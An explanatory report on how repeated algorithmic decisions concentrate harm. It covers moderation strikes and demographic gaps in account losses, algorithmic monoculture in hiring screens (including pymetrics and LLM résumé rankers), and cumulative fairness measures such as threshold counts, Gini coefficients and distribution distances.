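A platform that removed nothing would avoid false positives, but it would leave people exposed to all the abuse sent to them. Suppose two people each receive 200 abusive messages a year, and the filter catches 90% of the messages sent to the first and 80% of those sent to the second. That ten-point difference doubles the number of abusive messages that get through, from 20 for the first person to 40 for the second.

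Moderation services can miss abuse of a group and also flag acceptable posts about it. Hartmann and colleagues found that all five services missed implicit hate speech, which avoids slurs and often doesn't name its target. They missed it especially often when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people, yet they also flagged too many acceptable texts about them. Lowering the cut-off for removal would catch more abuse but also remove more acceptable posts, and raising it would do the reverse. To reduce both errors, a provider needs a classifier that better distinguishes abuse from acceptable posts.

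Whether a comment counts as missed abuse also depends on who judges it. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) used ratings that 16,221 people in the US gave to 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Given the same comments, women wanted to remove 33% and men 30%. Asian respondents wanted to remove 39%, Black respondents 35% and Hispanic respondents 33%. White respondents wanted to remove fewer than any of these three groups.

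Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from these respondents. For each comment, the program picked one team member who had rated it and followed that person's judgment. They measured how much of the toxicity each group perceived had disappeared.

When the moderators matched the US population, moderation removed 17.5% of the toxicity that women perceived and 14.9% of what men perceived. When the moderators were mostly male, as on Reddit, the figures were 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. Black users got the least protection of any racial group in all four realistic pools, with moderation removing 10.6% to 13.5% of the toxicity they perceived. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users got less protection than others until they made up about 40% of the moderators. Recruiting moderators in proportion to the population would therefore narrow most of the gaps but leave some open.

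These simulations don't estimate what happens on real platforms, where moderators follow written rules. Part of the extra protection may come simply from removing more comments, since some groups want more removed. People who wrote those comments could then collect more strikes.

### Who reports losing posts and accounts

In 2021, *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, by Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, surveyed 909 adults in the US about whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Of these, 29% had lost content and 12% had lost an account.

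The table also gives odds ratios, which compare groups after allowing for characteristics such as age, income and education. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Comparison | Lost content | Odds ratio | Lost an account | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender and cisgender people | 46% and 26% | 3.2 | 19% and 10% | 4.0 |
| Conservatives and moderates | 34% and 25% | 1.8 | 21% and 10% | 2.9 |
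| Black and white people | No significant difference | 1.4 | 16% and 10% | 2.5 |

In all three comparisons, the odds ratio is larger for accounts than for content. A strike system would tend to produce this pattern, but the survey is weak evidence that one did. The margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance, and people also lost accounts because of hacking, alleged spam or disputes over their real names.

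In a second survey, 207 people who had lost content or an account reported what the sites had removed. All were conservative, transgender or Black, and some belonged to more than one group.

- Among 70 conservatives, 14 described losing posts that the researchers judged to be clear misinformation. Conservatives were also more likely than the others to have lost hate speech, offensive posts, posts about Covid-19 and adult content that broke the rules.
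- Among 66 transgender people, 14 had lost posts as "adult" that seemed to follow the site's rules, including educational material about surgery. One person described losing videos of their cats. Another ten had lost posts that criticized a dominant group, such as men or white people.
- Among 100 Black people, 11 had lost posts about racism or racial justice.

Haimson and colleagues concluded that the conservatives' removed posts had often broken the sites' rules, while the removed posts of transgender and Black people were often acceptable or unclear cases. However, the researchers could not see the posts and had to rely on what people told them.

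Self-reports like these can't show how often a platform is wrong. If 30 out of 100 people in one group lose a post that broke no rule, and 30 out of 100 in another lose a post that broke a rule they think is unfair, both groups would report the same rate of removals they disagreed with. The survey also didn't record how much people posted, so a group that posts more could report more removals at the same error rate. To measure wrongful removals, researchers would need the posts, independent judgments of whether they broke the rules, and a count of the acceptable posts that stayed up.

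A platform has most of this information. In 2019, Facebook employees studied a proposed system for automatically disabling Instagram accounts and found it about 50% more likely to disable accounts of users whose activity suggested they were Black than accounts of users who seemed to be white, according to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*. Managers reportedly told them to stop the research. Business Insider's *Black Instagram users were 50% more likely than white users* (2020) added that Instagram later introduced a slightly different version and that Facebook called the researchers' method flawed. The finding covers all disabled accounts, so it doesn't show how many were disabled by mistake.

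### What people do after a removal

A removal can harm a user even if they keep their account. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11,795,036 moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, involving 9,285,410 users in 61,261 communities. They estimated whether people then followed the rules more closely or began to censor themselves.

People complied more and censored themselves less after a removal by a bot than after one by a human moderator. Self-censorship was strongest when the notice came from a community's shared moderator account, with no individual named. A detailed explanation worked well for routine violations but could backfire for serious ones.

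The study doesn't prove that bots cause better behavior, because moderators may leave simple matters, such as a missing title tag, to bots and handle the harder disputes themselves. Self-censorship also complicates any count of lost accounts. Someone who stops writing about racism after two wrongful strikes may never get a third, so they keep the account, and the posts they would have written don't appear in any total.

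The Reddit figures also suggest that few people face repeated removals. Users averaged 1.27 events each, so at least 73% of them had just one. In a strike system, most of the risk of losing an account would fall on the remaining 27% or fewer.

### The Oversight Board's decision

On June 4, 2026, the Oversight Board ruled for the first time on whether Meta had been right to close an account permanently. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The account had not quite reached the strike limit, but Meta disabled it because of the threats, and the Board upheld that decision.

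The Board was more critical of how Meta had reached its decision. Meta acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, an option that most targets of abuse don't have. The delay may also have harmed the account's owner, who might have changed his behavior if Meta had penalized him earlier.

The Board also criticized Meta's two routes to a ban. One closes an account after a single "egregious" violation, and the other counts ordinary and "severe" strikes. The Board found it hard to tell "egregious" from "severe", and noted the contradiction over whether 30-day restrictions start at five strikes or ten. For egregious violations, it wanted Meta to have an option between banning an account permanently and letting strikes accumulate, such as a long suspension.

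When a single error can close an account and such errors are very rare, a group with twice the error rate loses accounts at about twice the rate. The same difference in error rates can produce a much larger difference in account losses when closure requires several strikes.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued guiding principles instead of formal recommendations, which Meta would have had to answer within 60 days. The principles include publishing the number of strikes that closes an account, letting users explain their appeals in writing, and prioritizing human review in borderline cases. LatestLY (2026) reported the next day that Meta said it would evaluate the Board's points before responding formally. Meta doesn't appear to have published a response since.

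The Oversight Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases. It announced one such case on December 2 in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta had disabled an Instagram account over a slur in its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders, although the account had posted nothing else.

The June decision is about due process, and the Board didn't measure whether any group loses more accounts than another. Some of the more than 750 public comments alleged bias, but people who had lost accounts had a reason to write in. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell wrote that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for legitimate reasons. No public data appear to show how many closures are errors, or how those errors are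 distributed among groups. In October, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta reports how many accounts it removes but has no public metrics for how well its enforcement works during elections.

The Board wants platforms to break down their figures on disabled accounts by rule, region and language. This breakdown could show that speakers of one language lose more accounts than speakers of others, but not whether Black or transgender users lose more.

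In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would take on more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals. A spokesman later said that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes overall than human staff and catch 10% more violations, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. If every user's false positive rate fell by 13%, the second user's risk in the three-strike example would drop from 7.9% to 5.7%.

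A platform's overall false positive rate can fall while one group's rate rises. Suppose 90% of users have a false positive rate of 0.5% and the other 10% have a rate of 1%. A new system changes these rates to 0.4% and 1.2%. If everyone posts equally often, the platform makes 13% fewer wrongful removals. But someone in the smaller group who writes 100 acceptable posts now has an 11.9% chance of losing their account, up from 7.9%.

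## What happens when many employers screen with one vendor's models?

Nobody counts a job applicant's rejections across employers the way a social media platform counts a user's strikes. If employers judge applicants separately, someone wrongly rejected by one still has a fair chance with the next. But if they all buy screening software from the same company, the next employer may repeat the mistake.

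Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many organizations make decisions with the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a field of identical plants. Bommasani and colleagues cite estimates that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used the same vendor, HireVue, in 2023.

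*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, presents an early formal model of how employers can all adopt the same algorithm and be worse off as a result. In the model, two employers each hire one person. A shared algorithm is more accurate than either employer's own method, so both prefer it. Yet the two people they hire can be worse on average than if each employer had used its own method, because the second employer to hire gets no independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

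### Counting the people whom everyone rejects

Systemic rejection occurs when every decision-maker a person applied to rejects them. Some of it would happen without monoculture, so researchers compare the observed rate with an independence baseline. This is the rate they would expect if each decision-maker kept its rejection rate but decided independently.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to the same three employers, and each employer rejects 40% of them. If the employers' decisions were independent, all three would reject 6.4% of the applicants (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), or 64 people. If all three used the same model with the same cut-off, they would reject the same 400 people.

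A rate above the baseline doesn't prove that employers share an algorithm. Suppose each employer rejects 10% of the half of applicants who suit the work well and 70% of the half who suit it poorly. The overall rejection rate is still 40%, but about 172 people would now get three rejections, even if the employers shared no algorithm. The baseline treats all applicants as alike, so real differences between them can account for some of the excess.

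### How an error can follow an applicant

The vendor in the 2026 study, pymetrics, screened applicants with online games. Each person played 12 or 16 games, 12 of which were the same for every position. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5.

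Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days. If they applied elsewhere in that time, pymetrics fed their stored results into the next employer's model, so one poor performance could count against them for nearly a year. Models weighted the results differently, but those with similar weights would produce similar decisions. Companies also shared 42 of the models, so an applicant who failed one of these at one company would fail it at any other company that used it.

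Vendors' errors can coincide even if they don't share a model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) proposed that decision-makers who share components, such as training data, produce more similar outcomes. Tests supported this for shared training data. When organizations adapted the same large general-purpose model to their own tasks, the effect on similarity depended on how they adapted it.

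*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows how a gap in shared data can have this effect. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is a capable person with an unusual background, and several models learn from the same 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that the records include nobody with that background. Every model may then reject such people, and retraining on the same records wouldn't help. With 5,000 records, the chance of missing them falls to 0.7%. Training a separate model for each employer can help when errors come instead from random choices during training, even if the models use the same data.

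### Racial gaps at single positions

Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people, from December 2018 to December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics had no veto over the findings.

The researchers looked for adverse impact, which under US guidance means that a group's selection rate falls short of the four-fifths rule and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. They tested every position with at least 30 applicants of known race and corrected for the false positives that hundreds of tests would produce.

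| Group | Share recommended overall | Impact ratio overall | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |

Every group passes the four-fifths rule overall, as pymetrics's own researchers had reported, but there are gaps at individual positions. The models for 10.62% of the positions tested had an adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The share of applications may be so much larger than the share of positions partly because a statistical test detects a gap more easily where many people apply.

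If the models for those 82 positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed, or about 7% of all the applications Black people submitted. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, or about 4%.

Pymetrics's models didn't use race, names or résumés, and the company tried to remove bias from each one. Sarah Bana, one of the study's researchers, guessed in an interview with Smith (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that behavior in the games stands in for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people pop balloons, and someone in poverty may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. The current employees used as examples for the models may also be mostly of one race. Bana stressed that the study has no causal evidence.

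Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, which left many positions with too few applicants of known race to test. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the affected positions and people. The percentages could also be wrong in either direction if people who report their race do better or worse at the games than people who don't.

A model used by only one employer could have the same racial gap, so these results don't depend on monoculture. Monoculture could make the gap matter more, because an applicant who does badly at the games may face them again at other employers.

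### People whom no model recommended

About 84% of applicants applied to only one pymetrics position. Among those who applied to four, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a baseline from the rejection rates of the positions each person chose. The observed rate of getting no recommendation was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

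The table below gives a rougher baseline that assumes every position rejects the same share of applicants. The average rejection rate across all applications was 41.8%, and 50% is a more cautious figure.

| Positions applied to | People | Observed systemic rejection | Baseline at 41.8% | Baseline at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | 10% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 522 | 4% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The result for ten positions is at least 40 times the baseline but is based on only about 20 people. The result for four positions is a smaller multiple of the baseline, but it is more reliable because it covers about 3,600 people.

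Some of the excess may have causes other than different employers making the same mistake. The study counted positions, not employers, so one person's four applications could all have gone to the same company. The 1,746 positions also used only 555 models, so the same model could have screened a person more than once. People who find a job usually stop applying, so those with many applications would include more people who had been repeatedly unsuccessful. Some applicants may also have suited none of the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well people would have done the work, so they can't say how many of the rejections were mistakes.

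The records also end with pymetrics's recommendation, so they don't show whom the employers hired. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so the researchers think an employer was very likely to reject anyone pymetrics didn't recommend.

### What if everyone applied everywhere?

Pymetrics could rerun its models on stored game results, which allowed a test that would be impossible with human recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues chose 1,000 applicants at random and checked how each would have fared with every available model. They got results for 939 people and 495 models. Every person was recommended by at least 52 of the models, or about 11%.

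Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also tried a narrower version. They linked each applicant to the models that applicant had faced and to any other model that shared an applicant with one of those. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set. Systemic rejection fell below 0.1% only when people applied to 25 models, compared with 10 models under the independence baseline.

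The figure of 25 is for the whole sample, and some people would need many more applications. If the least successful person chose among the 495 models at random, they would need about 60 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation. A recommendation would only get them as far as a human recruiter.

### Employers with separate systems

Bommasani and colleagues checked whether ordinary hiring also exceeds the baseline by using an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. The baseline's predictions were close to the results. Among invented applicants with three applications, it predicted that 43.8% would hear from no employer, and 41.6% heard from none. Among those with 15 applications, it predicted 1.6%, and the actual figure was 1.9%. The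 researchers suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by one vendor.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The economists designed their résumés to be equally appealing, but real applicants differ in suitability, and the earlier example with three employers shows that such differences alone can nearly triple systemic rejection. Bommasani and colleagues also had to group the invented applications into "people", which they did by name and a few other traits. A better test would follow real applicants to employers that use different vendors.

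### Mistakes that several companies share

An earlier audit, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), could identify mistakes because the right answers were known. It examined commercial programs from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The tasks were recognizing spoken commands, emotions in faces and the sentiment of a text, and three companies' programs attempted each one.

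On a set of 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, the three speech programs had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7% of recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%. On a set of 30,000 spoken commands, all three would fail on about one recording if their errors were independent, but they failed together on about 300.

Some recordings are harder than others, which would produce part of this excess. But Toups and colleagues had no difficulty labeling a sample of faces that all three emotion programs had misread, so shared failures don't always mean that a case is hard for people.

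Improving one company's program did little for the people whom every program failed. Cases that both other programs had also got wrong made up 27% of a program's errors before it improved, but on average only 10% of the errors it corrected. Amazon's program, for example, corrected 303 errors in judging the sentiment of reviews, and for each one, at least one competitor's program had already been right.

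### Language models as screeners

Employers increasingly use large language models to read applications. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated up to 20 employers with the same job description, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants.

If all 20 employers had used the same model, 75% of applicants would have gotten no interview. The employers used a variety of models, and about 20% of applicants got none. That is still far more than the about 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen independently.

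Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job. To separate errors from sound judgments, Kim and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ratings of 450 résumé-job pairs. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, and the more accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies. If every employer picks the best model it can find, employers' mistakes could become more alike. The newest models in this test are now about two years old.

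*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten newer models, each from a different company. Each model chose between two invented candidates for each of 760 vacancies in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age, but kept that candidate's skills and experience the same. They counted a candidate as systemically rejected if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival.

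If each model had been equally likely to favor either candidate, this would have happened about 1% of the time. It happened 5.6% of the time with base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 17.3% of the time after post-training, which teaches models to follow instructions. Most of the increase came from models agreeing more closely about candidates' qualifications, so many of these rejections may have been sound.

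Systemic rejection averaged 20.1% for the older versions of candidates and 14.5% for the younger ones. Qualifications can't explain this gap, because the same candidates appeared as both younger and older people. Post-training made the models 3.6 percentage points less favorable to older candidates on average, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. Unlike the pymetrics models, these models tended to favor Black candidates slightly.

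Bone and colleagues tested fairly small models that anyone can download, and gave them short profiles instead of full résumés. Employers who use larger models and write their own instructions might get different results.

### Does monoculture leave more people without jobs?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the fear of exclusion is mistaken. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Under a shared ranking, the first employer hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. Candidates rejected by one employer can still be hired by another because their strongest competitors leave the pool.

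Separate algorithms would help more people if each employer hired everyone above a fixed score. In the earlier example, 936 of the 1,000 applicants would get at least one offer, compared with 600 under a shared model. But this assumes the employers have jobs for all of them, and Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to think using more vendors creates jobs. The one small exception they note is that employers who all pursue the same candidates may fail to fill some posts.

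Some applicants may gain from monoculture. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market of 60 applicants and 30 employers with one job each. When all the employers used the same model, the people who found jobs tended to get employers they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from. Sending many applications also mattered less. Someone who sent 30 was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random. That could help people who can't spend months applying. But applicants with the highest human ratings were less likely to get a job than when employers used different models.

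Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole group. Ninety separate algorithms can shut out a group even if none of them ranks its members low. Suppose one employer ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. If the employers each hire their first choice, B gets no job despite being second on both lists. So whether a single algorithm or many separate ones are more likely to exclude a group depends on the biases of the available algorithms.

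Under this argument, a group is excluded only if none of its members gets a job, so a market that left 20% of one group and 5% of another jobless would not count. The effect of sharing a vendor on such partial gaps depends on the direction of the models' biases. If half of the available models favored older applicants and half favored younger ones, employers using different models would partly offset one another, while a single shared model would favor the same age group at every employer. If nearly all models disfavor older applicants, as in the test by Bone and colleagues, switching vendors would do little to help those applicants.

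In the pymetrics data, 4% of people got no recommendation from ten positions. This systemic rejection doesn't represent extra unemployment, because the number of jobs is fixed and other applicants presumably filled those posts. The fixed number of jobs doesn't affect the finding about race, which concerns who gets through.

### Is being considered worth something in itself?

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrary decisions usually become a moral problem only when the same algorithm, or several based on the same data, shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities. In her summary of a talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), Creel added that human mistakes usually vary, whereas a person assessed repeatedly by the same model may keep getting the same wrong rejection.

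Hedden and Raghavan discuss a later manuscript in which Creel focuses on whether applicants are considered. She holds that applicants have a chance at a job only if their score guarantees that a human will consider them. Those whom every employer screens out could reasonably object to the system, she argues, if a cheap alternative would reduce their number without simply moving the burden to others. She proposes that each employer add some randomness to its screening.

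In the example with 1,000 applicants and one shared model, each employer could let through a random tenth of the 400 people below the cut-off. Each would have 40 more applications to read, and the number of people rejected by all three employers would fall from 400 to about 292.

Hedden and Raghavan answer by comparing hiring to sport. A team that misses the playoffs still had a chance to win the championship when the season began, and an applicant screened out by software also had a chance before applying. They accept that getting past a screen can build confidence or lead to useful interview practice, and that human consideration might be good in itself. But they think such consideration will often be worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, especially if that person never learns they were considered.

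Hedden and Raghavan's answer is most convincing when human review would not have changed the result. But they analyze hiring in which algorithms make the whole decision, so they mostly set aside capable applicants whom the software undervalues and who need a person to read their applications. The number of people considered is also more flexible than the number of jobs. Pymetrics recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, so less similar models could have given more people at least one recommendation without adding jobs.

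### Who stays out of work, and for how long?

Even with a fixed number of jobs, the burden of unemployment can fall on a few people or on many. If ten people in a pool of 100 are out of work each month, the total is 120 months of unemployment a year. The same ten people could each go 12 months without work, or all 100 could be out of work at different times, for an average of 1.2 months each.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture could keep the same people out of work if its algorithm never changed its rankings, but they expect a good algorithm to respond to recent performance and new qualifications. Separate algorithms can also repeatedly exclude the same person. If the two employers in the earlier example reversed their rankings the next year, B would again be second on both lists and get nothing.

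The pymetrics models fell short of that standard for at least part of the year, because they reused the same game results for up to 330 days. Bommasani and colleagues point out that long unemployment can reduce a person's chance of getting interviews, so repeated rejections in that period could start a feedback loop. Their data don't record whether people later found work or remained unemployed, so it's unknown whether this happened.

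A shared system can also stop learning about people, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform scroll past a profile, the platform may treat this as a sign of low quality and stop showing it. Recruiters with separate information would be more likely to find that candidate. In simulations of 200 rounds of hiring, employers with separate initial information did better than employers that shared one equally limited set. Pooling all the employers' information in a single system worked best for hiring, but the researchers doubt this is always practical.

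### Where the number of places can grow

Limited capacity is a weaker assumption for lending than for hiring, though Hedden and Raghavan treat the two as roughly similar because lenders have limited money and people can take on only so much debt. A lender that approves everyone above a cut-off makes more loans when more applicants pass, and it may be able to borrow more money to fund them. If the three employers in the example were lenders with enough funds, they could lend to 336 more people by using separate models than by sharing one. Refusal by every lender could also leave a person with little credit history.

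Their own example of places without a fixed limit is film awards, since every jury could honor the same actor. The speech programs that Toups and colleagues studied are a more practical case, because a program can recognize one more person's speech without failing to recognize someone else's. Similarly, if several social media platforms used the same moderation model, a user whose acceptable posts it wrongly flagged could lose an account on all of them, and nobody else would gain one.

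## Which measures capture the total instead of the single decision?

Researchers have measured total burdens by hours without power, changes in average credit score, lost accounts and systemic rejections. Two reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same records.

Suppose a welfare office decides every month whether to pay a benefit to 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. Each month for a year, it denies the payment to 10% of A and 12% of B, so all twelve monthly reports show the same impact ratio of 0.98 (B's 88% approval rate divided by A's 90%).

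Two different patterns of denials over the year could produce these reports. If denials fall at random each month, 11.1% of A and 16.7% of B get three or more denials in the year. If they always fall on the same people, 10% of A and 12% of B lose all twelve payments, and nobody else loses any. The office can tell these patterns apart only if it links each person's decisions across months.

| Measure | Random denials: A | Random denials: B | Same people: A | Same people: B |
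|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denials per person | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Share with no denials | 28.2% | 21.6% | 90% | 88% |
| Share with three or more | 11.1% | 16.7% | 10% | 12% |
| Share with six or more | 0.05% | 0.14% | 10% | 12% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

### Totals, final results and thresholds

The simplest measure is the total burden per person:

total burden per person = all harms to the group's members ÷ number of members

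The average is 1.2 denials per person in A and 1.44 in B, so B's members lose 20% more payments. The office can calculate these averages from the monthly reports, but because they come from those reports, they don't show whether 120 people receive all of B's denials.

An end-to-end impact ratio compares how many people reach a final result:

end-to-end impact ratio = share of the group that succeeds ÷ share of the most favored group that succeeds

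If people need all twelve payments to keep their homes, the ratio is 0.76 when denials are random, which falls short of the four-fifths rule, and 0.98 when the same people lose every payment. But if one payment a year were enough, almost everyone would keep their homes under random denials, and the ratio would be 1. Someone who misses one payment also counts the same in the ratio as someone who misses twelve.

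A third measure counts the people who bear more than a set amount:

share above the threshold = members with at least k harms ÷ number of members

With random denials and a threshold of three, B's share is 1.5 times A's. With a threshold of six, it is 2.7 times A's, but the difference is about one person in 1,000. The office should therefore report the number of people as well as the ratio. With a threshold of three, someone with exactly three denials counts the same as someone with twelve.

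Electricity regulators already use thresholds. Concentric Energy Advisors (2026) warns that improving averages can hide places where service stays poor. It recommends two measures from an industry standard, which track customers with many outages (CEMI) and customers with long outages (CELID). In a draft rule, the Michigan Department of Licensing and Regulatory Affairs defines CEMI4 as the share of customers with four or more sustained outages. The Michigan Administrative Code requires figures from CEMI0 to CEMI10+, which together show nearly the whole distribution of outages across customers. For example, subtracting CEMI5 from CEMI4 gives the share of customers with exactly four.

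According to Bridge Michigan, the state's standard allows no more than 6% of customers to have repeated outages, falling to 5% by 2030. Because the limit applies to all customers together, a utility can meet it even when one group has far more repeated outages than the rest. For example, if a group makes up 20% of customers, 30% of its members could have repeated outages and the utility would still meet the 6% limit, as long as nobody else had them.

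Comparing neighborhoods can reveal unequal burdens. Pradhan and Chan found that Minnesota neighborhoods with the highest concentration of people of color were 47% more likely than others to lose power for more than half a day between 2020 and 2022, according to Grist's *A lack of data hampers efforts to fix racial disparities*.

### Adding up gaps over time

Instead of adding up harms, an auditor can add up the gaps between groups. Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, call the gap at one step "disparity" and its cumulative version "distortion". One of their measures of disparity is the squared difference between two groups' approval rates:

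cumulative disparity = sum over all months of (A's approval rate − B's approval rate)²

In the benefits example, each month adds 0.0004 (0.02 × 0.02), for a yearly total of 0.0048. Yin and colleagues define distortion as the amount by which the total exceeds an allowance, so if the office allowed 0.003, the distortion would be 0.0018.

Squaring makes large gaps count for more. A single month with a 24-point gap would add 0.0576, twelve times as much as a whole year of two-point gaps. But the measure uses only monthly rates, so its value is the same whether denials are random or repeatedly fall on the same people. It also doesn't show which group fared worse. If B fared worse by two points through June and A by two points from July, the total would still be 0.0048, although both groups would have lost the same number of payments.

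*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to the order of the calculation. Reducing each month to a single fairness score removes the information about who was ahead. An auditor who wants opposite gaps to cancel has to add up each person's or group's gains and losses before calculating a fairness score.

A discounted tally gives recent harms more weight. The power-shutoff program used one, and Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, give the general formula:

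new tally = γ × old tally + new harm

The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the latest decision counts, and at 1, every past decision counts in full. If γ is 0.9, someone who loses the payments for October, November and December ends the year with a tally of 2.71. Someone who loses those for January, February and March ends with 1.05, although both lost three payments.

Kumar and Yeoh favor discounting partly for technical reasons. With γ at 0.9, a person's tally can never exceed 10, even if they are denied every month forever. Without discounting, the tally can grow indefinitely, and in their experiments this kept a learning program from finding fair policies over long periods. They also cite evidence that people give less weight to distant events when they judge fairness. But someone who lost their home after a denial in January may still be homeless in December, so an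 auditor should also keep the undiscounted total.

### Concentration within a group and distance between groups

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly a burden is spread:

Gini coefficient = sum of the differences between every two people's totals ÷ (2 × n² × average total)

Here n is the number of people, and the sum counts each pair twice. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone bears the same burden and close to 1 if one person in a large group bears all of it. Within A, it is 0.46 with random denials and 0.90 if the same people lose every payment, so it distinguishes the two years. But it can't be used to tell which group is worse off. A has a higher coefficient than B in both years, although B loses more payments, because B's denials are spread over more people.

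To compare groups, an auditor can use the distance between their whole distributions, meaning the shares of each group with no denials, one denial, two denials and so on. One version is half the "L1 distance":

distance = ½ × sum over k of |share of A with k denials − share of B with k denials|

The total variation distance is the smallest share of B's members who would need a different total for the two distributions to match. It is 9% in the year when denials are random and 2% in the year when they always fall on the same people. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far each total would have to move, and is 0.24 denials per member in both years. In the year with random denials, 9% of B's members would need about 2.7 fewer denials each on average. In the other year, 2% would need twelve fewer each.

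A distance can show a difference that doesn't appear in the averages. Suppose the office denies 10% of each group every month, choosing people at random in A but the same people every time in B. Over a year, both groups average 1.2 denials per person, but 72% of B's members would need a different total for B's distribution to match A's. The auditor still has to look at the two distributions to judge which pattern is worse, because the distance only measures how much they differ.

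### Fairness over repeated rankings

Many systems rank people instead of approving or denying them. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, point out that a single ranking can't treat two equally suitable people equally, because whoever is on top gets more attention. They propose to judge a series of rankings by whether each person's total attention is proportional to their total relevance, which is the system's score for how well they suit the search. Both are shares of the whole in each ranking, so the measure is:

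unfairness = sum over all people of |total attention − total relevance|

Suppose two equally suitable workers appear in twelve rankings, and the top position gets 70% of the attention. If the order never changes, one worker collects 8.4 units of attention and the other 3.6, when each deserves 6. Each is 2.4 units away from the deserved amount, so the total unfairness is 4.8. If they take turns at the top, each collects 6 units and the total unfairness is zero.

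This measure would fit the benefits example only if the office ranked applicants and paid those at the top. It also depends on the relevance scores, so if the system undervalues B's members, their low share of attention counts as deserved under the formula. Biega and colleagues suggest aiming for equal attention instead when a ranking may be biased and nobody can reliably correct it. They also note that the sum doesn't show how the unfairness is distributed. A total of 4.8 could come from two people who are each off by 2.4 or from 48 people who are each off by 0.1.

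### When adding up reveals a gap, and when it hides one

*Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that looks fair in each of two rounds. In the first round, it rejects all its applicants, one blue and 100 red. In the second, it approves all its applicants, 100 blue and one red. The two groups have equal approval rates in each round, but over both rounds the bank approves 100 of 101 blue applicants and only one of 101 red ones.

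Averaging the approval rates of the two rounds would give both groups 50%. Xu and colleagues therefore add before they divide:

long-term benefit rate = total approvals ÷ total applicants

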